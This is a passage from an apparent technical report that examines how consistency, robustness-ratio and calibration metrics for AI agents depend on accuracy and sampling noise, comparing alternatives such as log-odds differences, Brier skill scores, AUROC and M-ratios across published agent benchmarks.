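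They then used each problem's success rate in half of its runs to predict the outcomes of the other half. Discrimination was 0.97 across problems, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they compared successful and failed runs of the same problem, it was exactly 0.5, because every run of a problem had the same prediction. A deployer could use past success rates to decide which problems to send to a person, but not to tell which attempt at a problem will succeed.

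A high ICC doesn't guarantee that anyone can recognise the difficult tasks in advance. In the largest of the four sets of runs, Srinivasan and colleagues tried to predict success from simple features of the problem description, such as its length and whether it included code. Failures were concentrated on certain problems, but these features gave little indication of which ones, with discrimination of only about 0.57.

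The probability that two runs of the same task agree is 1 − 2P(1 − P)(1 − ICC), where P is accuracy, so the ICC alone does not determine it. GPT-4o's ICC on GAIA Level 3 was less than half of GPT-5's, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's single-run results there as "essentially unreliable". But two GPT-4o runs agreed 91% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5, mostly because GPT-4o nearly always failed.

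## Do accuracy ratios isolate robustness to changed conditions?

The Princeton study uses the same formula for tool faults, altered interfaces and reworded instructions:

**min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1)**

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when tools fail scores 0.9. An agent that happens to do better under faults scores 1, because the formula caps the ratio at 1. Princeton University's overall robustness score is the average of the three ratios.

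Dividing by normal accuracy removes its influence only if the change destroys the same share of every agent's successes.

### Most agents reach the ceiling

On *Benchmark*, the tracker's page of GAIA results, 10 of the 15 agents have a fault score of 1.00 and 8 have an interface score of 1.00, while prompt scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The pattern is similar for an earlier set of 13 agents in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where 12 scored at least 0.95 for faults and prompt scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. *Key Findings*, the tracker's summary, concludes that agents handle technical failures gracefully but remain vulnerable to changes in wording, and calls this counterintuitive.

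The fault test may have been easy. If only about 2% of tool calls ended in a fault, as the published code implies, an agent making ten calls would meet a fault in 19% of its runs, by this report's calculation. An agent that never recovered would still score 0.81, and one that recovered three times out of four would score 0.95. Nine in ten of the simulated faults were also obvious, such as timeouts, server errors and lost connections. The rest gave the agent incomplete, malformed or empty data.

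The interface changes were mild too. In the published GAIA example, the software put a question in lower case, wrote out the date and added "Please" and "Thank you". In τ-bench, the software renamed tool parameters but translated the agent's calls back before running them.

Other studies found much larger effects from harder tests. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected one tool call in ten at random, which noticeably lowered performance at every task length and difficulty. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that success fell sharply for agents that normally do well, especially when the change affected what tools returned. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) switched the required format of function calls from JSON to XML. The accuracy of Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold fell to 0.1% because the model kept writing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags,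 although the same calls succeeded in JSON.

Rabanser and colleagues report larger prompt effects on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that a reworded customer request still leads to a small set of valid tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

They also observe that fault and interface robustness stay about the same from GAIA's easy tasks to its hard ones, and infer that robustness is largely separate from task difficulty. Although accuracy falls from level to level, this is weak evidence for the ratio, because scores close to 1 would barely move between levels whatever the true relation between robustness and accuracy. The test needs agents whose accuracy drops when faults are introduced or interfaces change.

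### When the ratio is the right measure

A fault that ruins a tenth of every agent's successes gives a ratio of 0.9 at any accuracy.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides data close to this case. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that require a chain of tool calls, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. The software makes a chosen tool fail either explicitly (with an error message) or implicitly (with a plausible but wrong answer), and either temporarily or permanently. Every model gets the same faulty response on the same task. When the failure is explicit and permanent, the agent has to find another route, or stop gracefully if there is none.

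The table gives results for seven of the nine models. The last three columns are this report's calculations. The last column shows the drop in the log-odds of success, which are the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

| Model | Normal success | With a tool permanently down | Ratio | Drop in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5% | 16.5% | 0.40 | 25.0 | 1.28 |
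| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.0% | 18.8% | 0.45 | 23.3 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 15.5% | 0.37 | 26.8 | 1.38 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 22.8% | 0.40 | 33.8 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 34.8% | 0.50 | 35.0 | 1.47 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 71.3% | 30.0% | 0.42 | 41.3 | 1.75 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 77.0% | 27.0% | 0.35 | 50.0 | 2.20 |

Normal success nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the ratio has no clear trend. The other two measures rise, so they would make better models look more fragile. For this kind of fault, the ratio seems the best of the three.

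The ratio also changes when robustness itself changes. Zhu and colleagues reran the models with a prompt that warned them about tool failures. For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, this raised success under temporary implicit faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, while normal success fell from 71.3% to 68.8%. The ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.63.

If success under faults is always 40% of normal success, it rises 2.5 times more slowly than normal success as models improve, even though no model has become less robust. Zhu and colleagues report that fault tolerance improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than basic task execution, and a constant ratio may explain some of that gap.

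Accuracy ratios can differ between agents even when none can recover from a fault, because a fault is more likely in tasks that need more tool calls. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks need five calls and half need 20, and each call has a 2% chance of ending the run. An agent would still complete about 90% of the short tasks it normally solves, but only 67% of the long ones. An agent that normally solves only the short tasks therefore has a ratio of 0.90, while one that normally solves every task has a ratio of 0.79. The stronger agent looks less robust because it also solves the long tasks.

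### When the ratio depends on accuracy

If a change lowers every agent's accuracy by ten percentage points, an agent that starts at 80% has an accuracy ratio of 0.88, and one that starts at 30% has a ratio of 0.67. The ratio also rises with accuracy if a change reduces every agent's odds of success by the same factor, as in the earlier example of faults that halve the odds.

If that factor is m, the ratio is m / (1 − P + mP). A fall of 0.5 in the log-odds makes m about 0.61. The ratio is close to m when accuracy is near 0% and approaches 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. Every gain in accuracy raises the robustness score, even though the changed conditions affect the odds by the same factor.

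*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, calls the ratio "independent of the absolute performance magnitude". It also notes that its robustness metric, which combines relative and absolute losses, gives a lower score to the model with lower normal accuracy when two models lose the same number of points. That may be reasonable, but it is a choice about how to define equal robustness.

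There are at least four ways to make that choice. The table compares an agent that normally has 90% accuracy with one that normally has 30%, and each pair of numbers gives the 90% agent first.

| Effect of the change | New accuracy | Ratio | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins a tenth of successes | 81%, 27% | 0.90, 0.90 | 9, 3 | 1.90, 1.04 | 0.75, 0.15 |
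| Costs ten points | 80%, 20% | 0.89, 0.67 | 10, 10 | 2.00, 1.14 | 0.81, 0.54 |
| Adds a tenth to errors | 89%, 23% | 0.99, 0.77 | 1, 7 | 1.10, 1.10 | 0.11, 0.36 |
| Lowers log-odds by 0.5 | 84.5%, 20.6% | 0.94, 0.69 | 5.5, 9.4 | 1.55, 1.13 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each measure is constant in only one row. The absolute drop is the easiest to understand, but an agent with 12% accuracy can't lose more than 12 points. The relative rise in errors suits very accurate agents, whose users notice when failures double. It is nearly useless for weak agents, because one that fails 70% of the time can't increase its errors by half.

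The log-odds difference has no such limits, and it fits a plausible account of what happens if a change makes every task harder by the same amount. But it is infinite if an agent succeeds in every run or fails in every run, and very noisy near those extremes. With 130 independent runs, the standard error of one agent's log-odds is about 0.18 at 50% accuracy and 0.88 at 99%.

The drop in overall accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on half of its tasks and an 80% chance on the other half, and a change lowers the log-odds of success on every task by 1. Overall accuracy falls from 50% to 34%, so its log-odds fall by only 0.66.

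Multiple-choice tests need a further correction because guessing limits how far accuracy can fall. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) subtracts chance accuracy from both scores before dividing, which gives the share of above-chance accuracy that a system keeps. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%, so a model that falls from 45% to 35% has lost half of its advantage over guessing, although the ordinary ratio is 0.78. The correction would make little difference on GAIA and τ-bench, where guesses are rarely right.

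### The same results on different scales

The choice of measure can reverse a published conclusion. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks each from APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which covers long tasks with ordinary software. Each perturbed run changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. The change removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. These 12 combinations gave 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

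Xu and colleagues divide the loss in accuracy by normal accuracy, which gives one minus the accuracy ratio, so that weak models don't seem robust just because they have little to lose. This relative loss averaged 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, so they conclude that the changes hurt agents more on Toolathlon after accounting for its lower baseline.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | After the change | Ratio | Drop in points | Fall in log-odds |
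|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3% | 55.0% | 0.78 | 15.3 | 0.66 |
| Toolathlon | 25.0% | 18.4% | 0.74 | 6.6 | 0.39 |

By this report's calculation, APEX-Agents is affected more on both other measures. The data are not enough to tell which description is right, and the difference between 0.78 and 0.74 is too small to rely on when the baselines are 45 points apart.

Across the ten models in Toolathlon, the ratio rose with normal accuracy (correlation 0.85), while the drop in points had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.17). The fall in log-odds was smaller for more accurate models (about −0.8), which agrees with the ratio. This agreement is only weak support for the ratio, because at low accuracy P and P / (1 − P) are nearly equal, so the two measures have to give similar results. On APEX-Agents, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was −0.06.

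The most convincing comparisons are between agents with similar baselines. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both had 64.0% normal accuracy on APEX-Agents, but after the changes Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1% and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0% to 80.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0% to 47.0%. No choice of scale would reverse either result, and neither could have been predicted from normal accuracy.

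Similar accuracy ratios can correspond to very different effects when baselines differ. *ReliabilityBench* reports that accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when evaluators perturbed its tasks, a ratio of 0.91. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 34.0% to 29.7% on Toolathlon, a ratio of 0.87. Errors almost quadrupled in the first case, and the log-odds of success fell by 1.44, compared with 0.20 in the second.

The Princeton results contain a similar pair. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku has 20.5% accuracy and an interface score of 0.94, while GPT-5.5 has 79.5% accuracy and a score of 0.92. Their overall robustness scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.97. But the altered interfaces lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 6.4, or 0.08 and 0.36 in log-odds. The example shows that a weak agent can get a high ratio, but not that the two agents are equally robust.

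*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that models become robust on tasks they perform well. It mainly measures robustness by whether a model's outputs stay the same when the wording changes, to avoid using the same scores for robustness and performance. It reports similar trends for other metrics, including the relative drop in performance. But a constant shift in log-odds would make that drop shrink as accuracy rises, so this trend is not independent evidence for the paper's claim.

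### How the cap turns noise into a penalty

Suppose a change has no effect on an agent, and evaluators run 26 tasks once under each condition. The two accuracies will usually differ by chance. The ratio falls below 1 when accuracy is lower under the changed condition, but the cap keeps it at 1 when accuracy is higher. The expected score is therefore below 1 even though the agent is perfectly robust.

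The size of the penalty depends on accuracy:

1. If all runs are independent and have the same chance of success, each accuracy has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n), where n is the number of runs per condition.
2. The ratio then has a standard error of roughly √(2(1 − P)/(nP)). This is larger for weak agents because the same amount of noise is a greater share of a small accuracy.
3. If the ratio follows a normal distribution centred on 1, replacing everything above 1 with 1 lowers the mean by 0.4 standard errors. The expected score is about **1 − 0.56 × √((1 − P)/(nP))**.

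With 26 runs per condition, the approximate formula gives 0.83 at 30% accuracy and 0.94 at 80%. An exact calculation with binomial probabilities gives 0.86 and 0.95. The approximation exaggerates the penalty because it ignores that a low ratio usually comes with a baseline score that is high by chance, which makes the denominator larger. In both calculations, noise alone makes the less accurate agent look about ten points less robust.

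With five runs of each task under both conditions, the formula gives 0.92 and 0.98. Because the evaluators use the same tasks both times, the penalty is smaller still if outcomes tend to repeat. It is multiplied by √(1 − ICC), so an ICC of 0.75 halves it. A less consistent agent therefore gets a lower robustness score, so the cap mixes consistency with robustness, which the Princeton study is meant to keep separate.

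A ratio can be based on very few successes. By this report's calculation, Claude 3 Haiku's published figures are consistent with 16 successes in 78 runs under normal conditions and 15 with altered interfaces, in which case one more success with altered interfaces would have raised its ratio from 0.94 to a perfect 1.0. GPT-5.5's figures are consistent with 62 successes under normal conditions and 57 with altered interfaces.

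Evaluators can remove this penalty by publishing the ratio without a cap. Readers can then see from scores such as 1.1 how noisy the test is, and the lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel over many agents. The uncapped ratio still averages slightly above 1 when nothing has changed, because an unlucky baseline raises it more than a lucky one lowers it. The difference between the two accuracies does not have this bias.

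### Three ratios with one denominator

The statistician Karl Pearson described a related problem in 1897. In his example, someone assembles false skeletons from bones taken at random from a heap. A biologist then divides the lengths of each skeleton's thigh bone and shin bone by the length of its upper arm bone. The two ratios will correlate, as if the bones belonged together, because a short arm bone makes both ratios large. If all three bones vary by the same relative amount, the correlation is about 0.5.

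The three Princeton ratios all have normal accuracy as their denominator. If an agent scores above its true accuracy by chance in the normal runs, its fault, interface and prompt scores all come out too low. If each condition is equally noisy, the errors in any two of the scores have a correlation of about 0.5 before capping. Averaging the three therefore removes less noise than it would if each had its own baseline, and three low scores may all result from the same unusually good set of normal runs.

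The shared denominator also distorts the relation between robustness and accuracy. Suppose two agents each have a true accuracy of 30%, and a change in conditions affects neither. In the normal runs, one scores 40% and the other 20% by chance. Both should score about 30% in the perturbed runs, which gives ratios of about 0.75 and 1.5. The agent that seemed more accurate now seems less robust because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

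Regression to the mean therefore lowers the correlation between accuracy and the ratio, while the penalty from the cap raises it. A correlation near zero could result from the two effects offsetting each other. Evaluators can avoid the first effect by splitting the normal runs in two, as Guggenmos did with people's trials.

Kimi-K3 illustrates the risk. Xu and colleagues describe it as the most robust model on APEX-Agents because its accuracy fell only from 40.0% under normal conditions to 39.0% under changed ones. Most of the study's normal scores are multiples of 4%, which is what one run of 25 tasks would produce, so the 40.0% probably represents ten successes. If three more tasks had succeeded by chance in the normal run, the ratio of changed to normal accuracy would have been 0.75 instead of 0.98. On Toolathlon, where Kimi-K3's normal accuracy was 32.0%, its ratio was 0.72.

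### Effective robustness

Image classification researchers faced the same problem several years earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other damage. Their relative corruption error is the rise in a classifier's error rate on damaged images divided by the rise for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If AlexNet's error rate rises by 40 percentage points and a newer network's by 30, the newer network scores 75%.

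This measure is a ratio, but its denominator is the same for every classifier. Dividing by it puts mild and severe kinds of damage on a common scale, but for any one kind, classifiers are still ranked by how many percentage points of accuracy they lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness differed negligibly between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

Taori and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that estimates the relation between the two accuracies from data instead of fixing it in advance. They plotted many models' accuracy on a new set of images against their accuracy on the usual one and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) justifies this approach by noting that models with better normal accuracy usually do better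 on shifted data as well. Comparing shifted accuracy alone would therefore mostly reward models with higher normal accuracy.

According to *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), the line fits best when researchers convert both accuracies to log-odds. They then convert the line's prediction back to a percentage and subtract it from the observed accuracy. Suppose typical models with 60% normal accuracy get 48% on the new images, and those with 90% get 80%. A straight line in log-odds predicts 62% for a model with 75% normal accuracy. If the model gets 66%, its effective robustness is four percentage points.

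The typical models in this example have accuracy ratios of 0.80 and 0.89, so the ratio would rank the more accurate ones as more robust, although each does exactly as well as its normal accuracy predicts. If the fitted line has a slope of 1, typical models all lose the same amount in log-odds, so comparing log-odds differences identifies the same models as above the line.

Fitting the line to Xu and colleagues' Toolathlon results changes some of the judgments. By this report's calculation, the slope in log-odds is about 1.4, so better models lose less. Qwen3.8-Max has a poor ratio of 0.59, but its 7.1% is slightly above the 5.8% that the line predicts for such a weak model. Kimi-K3 has a better ratio, 0.72, but its 23.0% is below the predicted 25.7%. Ten models are far too few to fit a trustworthy line, and effective robustness is relative to the models used to fit it, so an average agent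 scores zero even if every agent is fragile.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) later criticised the choice of the normal test. It compares classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection from the photo site Flickr. The ImageNet test matches the training data of the ImageNet models but not that of the YFCC models. The YFCC models can therefore appear unusually robust because their accuracy on ImageNet is low. The paper proposes controlling for accuracy on test sets that match the training data of all the models.

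Agent evaluators have a similar problem if one developer has trained its agent on a benchmark's published tasks and another hasn't. The first agent's normal accuracy will be too high, and its losses on reworded tasks will look like a lack of robustness, though part of the loss may occur because memorised answers no longer help. Neither the ratio nor the log-odds difference can distinguish these two causes.

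A usable trend line doesn't always exist either. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends for many natural changes in images but not for all. Deliberate attacks are a clear exception. Ordinarily trained classifiers have almost no resistance to such attacks, however accurate the classifiers are, while special training gives some. The switch from JSON to XML looks like a similar exception for agents. Whether an agent can write valid XML probably depends on its training, and Kimi-K2's fall to 0.1% accuracy was not predictable from its normal accuracy.

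## Do calibration scores measure self-knowledge or success rate?

An agent that fails one time in five is much easier to use if its confidence shows which results need checking. The Princeton study's predictability metrics measure this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with outcomes. But the same outcomes determine accuracy, so an agent can get a better score by succeeding more often, without becoming better at judging its own work.

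### Asking an agent how sure it is

The Princeton study's agents could see the full record of the run when they rated their own work. The prompt first suggested points to consider, such as whether the agent had run into errors or had checked the answer against several sources, and then requested a number from 0 to 100. If the reply contained no usable number, the software estimated one from the errors during the run.

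Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reported confidence over a second model acting as judge, which adds cost and delay, and over a trained predictor, which needs labelled examples for every model. The reviewer on PREreview objected that self-reported confidence is known to be poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the prompt.

The ratings are also coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of models' ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. If an agent gives most of its runs the same rating, the ratings can't do much to separate good runs from bad ones.

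### Expected calibration error

The Princeton calibration score is one minus the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes three steps to compute:

1. Sort the runs into ten bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on).
2. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs.

Here an agent makes 20 runs and uses only three confidence levels:

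| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 45% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.24 and the calibration score is 0.76. Subtracting the agent's accuracy (55%) from its average confidence (79%) gives the same ECE without using bins. This works whenever an agent is overconfident in every bin.

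If an overconfident agent reports the same confidence on every task, its calibration score rises one for one with its accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.35 at 30% accuracy and 0.85 at 80%. If the agent is underconfident, every gain in accuracy lowers its score.

The dependence of calibration scores on success rate is acceptable for some purposes. If two agents both report 95% confidence, a user who takes that number at face value is misled less by the agent that succeeds 80% of the time than by the one that succeeds 30% of the time. The dependence becomes a problem when someone treats a higher score as evidence of better self-assessment.

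Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and suggest that post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence. That may be right, particularly for Claude models, which they single out. But they also found all agents severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models. When agents are overconfident, higher accuracy improves their calibration scores even if their stated confidence doesn't change. Publishing each agent's average confidence would show how much of the improvement came from lower stated confidence.

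A model can also get a perfect calibration score when its confidence ratings are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Cacioli, model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, although anyone who knows this pattern can identify every error.

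Small samples also slightly favour agents whose confidence ratings don't vary, because chance lowers their calibration scores less. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 130 independent runs, as many as the Princeton study has on τ-bench. If it spreads its confidence evenly over the ten bins, each bin holds 13 runs, and chance brings its expected score down to about 0.91. If it gives every run the same 60% confidence, its expected score is about 0.97.

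### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between confidence and outcome, correctly gives model A in Cacioli's example a worse score than model B (0.09 against 0.074). However, accuracy still affects the score in another way.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. If an agent uses a limited set of confidence levels:

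**Brier score = calibration term − resolution + P(1 − P)**

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the success rate at that level.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between the success rate at each level and overall accuracy. It is zero if the agent succeeds equally often whatever it reports.
- P(1 − P) is the variance of a single outcome. It depends only on accuracy.

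For the 20 runs above, the calibration term is 0.058, resolution is 0.030 and P(1 − P) is 0.2475, which gives a Brier score of 0.2755. Most of that score comes from P(1 − P), which is high because the agent's accuracy is near 50%.

An agent that reports its exact success rate as its confidence on every task has perfect calibration and no resolution, so only the third part of its Brier score remains. That score is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The Princeton version subtracts the score from one, which gives 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at both 90% and 10%.

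Princeton University describes the Brier score as splitting into calibration and refinement. This is the same split with the last two parts combined, so refinement includes P(1 − P). The university gives this split as its reason for leaving separate calibration and discrimination scores out of the overall average. But the P(1 − P) term means the Brier score also depends on the success rate, which is consistent with its near-perfect correlation with accuracy in *Safetywashing*.

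The effect is even stronger for an overconfident agent. If the agent always reports 95% confidence, the Princeton version of its score is 0.0975 + 0.9P, where P is its accuracy. The score is therefore 0.37 at 30% accuracy and 0.82 at 80%.

### Dividing out the base rate

Weather forecasters have a standard correction, the Brier skill score. It compares a forecaster with someone who always quotes the average:

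**Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [P(1 − P)]**

An agent that always reports its exact success rate scores 0, whatever that rate is, and one that reports 100% before every success and 0% before every failure scores 1. The agent with 20 runs scores −0.11, so a user would have done slightly better by ignoring its ratings and assuming a 55% chance of success each time.

If an agent reports the true success rate of each task, its skill score equals the intraclass correlation (ICC). Its calibration term is zero and its resolution is V, the variance of success rates across tasks, so its skill is V / [P(1 − P)], which is the ICC. To score higher, an agent would have to distinguish successful runs of a task from failed runs of the same task. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task can get a positive skill score only this way.

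The correction removes the base rate but not the effect of a fixed bias. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a skill score of −2.0 at 30% accuracy and −0.14 at 80%. The score reaches zero at 95% accuracy, then falls to −0.16 at 99% and −2.4 at 99.9%, where P(1 − P) is so small that a harmless understatement of about five percentage points produces a very negative score. At 100% accuracy the score is undefined.

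Sampling makes this worse. If an agent fails once in 130 runs and reports 100% confidence every time, its skill score is −0.01. If it had reported 50% on only the failed run, its score would be 0.75. The skill score is a clear improvement on the raw Brier score for moderately accurate agents, but for very accurate agents it needs many more failures than current benchmarks produce.

### Ranking successes above failures

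Discrimination avoids the problem of bias by using only the order of the confidence ratings. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In the 20-run example, the 11 successes and 9 failures form 99 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 51 pairs, and the two are tied in 33, so AUROC is (51 + 16.5) / 99 = 0.68. Ties matter because agents often repeat the same few confidence values. Princeton University's software counts each tie as half, but the formula printed in the paper counts it as zero. Under the printed formula, this agent would get 0.52, and an agent that always reports 95% would get 0 instead of 0.5.

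AUROC doesn't depend on the success rate as long as the distribution of confidence ratings stays the same among successes and among failures. Suppose an agent gives high confidence on 70% of its successes and 40% of its failures, and low confidence on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65 whether it succeeds on 30% of tasks or 80%.

In practice, those distributions shift with the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and a 10% chance on hard ones, and reports these figures. If half the tasks are easy, AUROC is 0.90. If nine in ten are easy, accuracy rises from 50% to 82% and AUROC falls to 0.74. If a developer improves the agent until it has a 90% chance on the hard tasks too, and it reports 90% for every task, AUROC drops to 0.5, even though the agent's reported probabilities were correct in all three cases.

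In the Princeton results, discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench in recent models, but on GAIA it has stalled and has worsened in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is harder to anticipate on the open web. Another possible explanation is that fewer tasks are obviously hopeless for stronger models, and failures on such tasks are the easiest to flag. Comparing the models only on tasks where their success rates are similar would help separate the two explanations.

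### Accepting only the most confident results

A deployer can use confidence ratings to accept the most confident results and send the rest to a person. The share accepted is the coverage, and the failure rate among accepted results is the risk. Plotting risk against coverage shows how much reliability the deployer gains by accepting fewer results.

Princeton University also turns this curve into a score, which it leaves out of the overall reliability average. Suppose five runs, from most to least confident, end in success, success, failure, success and failure:

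1. Accepting the top one, two, three, four or five results gives risks of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40. The average, called the area under the risk-coverage curve, is 0.197.
2. A perfect ranking would put both failures last, for an area of 0.13.
3. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 0.40 at every coverage, so its area is 0.40.
4. The excess area is 0.197 − 0.13 = 0.067, and the largest it counts is 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27. The score is 1 − 0.067/0.27 = 0.75.

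The subtraction and division are meant to remove the effect of the failure rate, since even a perfect ranking can't avoid failures at full coverage, but they remove only part of it. The next table shows the artificial agent that gives high confidence on 70% of its successes and 40% of its failures. At each accuracy, each of its two confidence levels equals its true success rate on the tasks given that confidence, so calibration is perfect in every row.

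| Accuracy | Brier score (one minus the error) | Brier skill score | AUROC | Risk-coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The risk-coverage score rises by half from the first row to the last. The skill score stays fairly steady up to 80% accuracy, then drops sharply. Only AUROC stays constant, because the example holds fixed what AUROC measures.

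Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' curves on τ-bench were indistinguishable from those of a random ranking. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the improvement was modest. On GAIA, most agents showed a modest ability to pick out their better answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well.

### Psychology's correction for task performance

Signal detection theory, psychologists' standard model, gives them a reason to expect AUROC to rise with performance. In this model, a person uses noisy evidence to choose between two options, and confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the dividing line. On an easy task, correct answers tend to lie far from the line and errors close to it, so confidence separates them well. On a hard task, both tend to lie close to the line, so confidence separates them less well. By this report's calculation,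 a person who uses the evidence perfectly has an AUROC of 0.66 when 69% of answers are correct and 0.80 when 84% are.

Signal detection theory measures performance as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence in the two cases being told apart. Someone who reports a missing word in 84% of sentences with a word missing, and in 16% of complete sentences, has a d′ of about 2. In 2012 Maniscalco and Lau proposed describing confidence ratings in the same units. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ of an ideal observer whose confidence ratings are as informative as the person's. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is the steadier of the two corrected measures that Guggenmos tested.

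An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. If a person has a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.8, their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.6. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means the ratings draw on information that the answers didn't use. An agent could score above 1 by checking its work after submitting it.

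Rahnev compared such measures on three datasets from human experiments. AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition, and meta-d′ rose by 2.47. The M-ratio fell by only 0.18, so dividing by performance removed nearly all of the dependence and slightly overcorrected. Subtracting performance instead produced a larger fall of 0.58, consistent with Guggenmos's results.

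The M-ratio is noisy, though. When Rahnev measured the same people on different days, their M-ratios had an intraclass correlation of only 0.42 with 400 trials a day, and 0.23 with 100. These correlations may be low partly because people's M-ratios really changed from day to day, or because people differed little from one another. Even so, they suggest that an M-ratio from a benchmark with 130 runs would be unreliable.

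*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task, so sampling noise was small.

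The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' ratings lost some of the available information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the M-ratio didn't differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and it followed d′ closely (a rank correlation of 0.9 across models and tasks). In one comparison, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked two models on different tasks in opposite orders. When the models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. AUROC is therefore most misleading when task difficulty changes.

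Agent evaluators can't simply adopt the M-ratio, because it needs a choice between two options. A GAIA question has any number of possible answers, and a τ-bench task has any number of possible final database states. Cacioli ran into this problem in an earlier version of a paper on factual questions, which used the M-ratio. The only workaround is to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction.

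Cacioli instead measures the share of uncertainty about correctness, in bits, that the confidence signal removes. In the 20-run example, the rating reduces uncertainty about a run's outcome from 0.993 bits to an average of 0.903 bits, a 9% reduction. This measure resembles the Brier skill score after the agent's ratings have been recalibrated, which would be 12% here.

The paper tested four small open models on 224,000 factual answers, using the models' internal token probabilities as confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the share ranged from 15% to 30%. It correctly predicted the models' ranking by how much accuracy they gained from answering only the half of the questions they were more confident about. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma-2-9B's rose only from 62.7% to 80.1%. But AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, so the share, a more elaborate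 measure, added little here.

### Agents that expect to succeed

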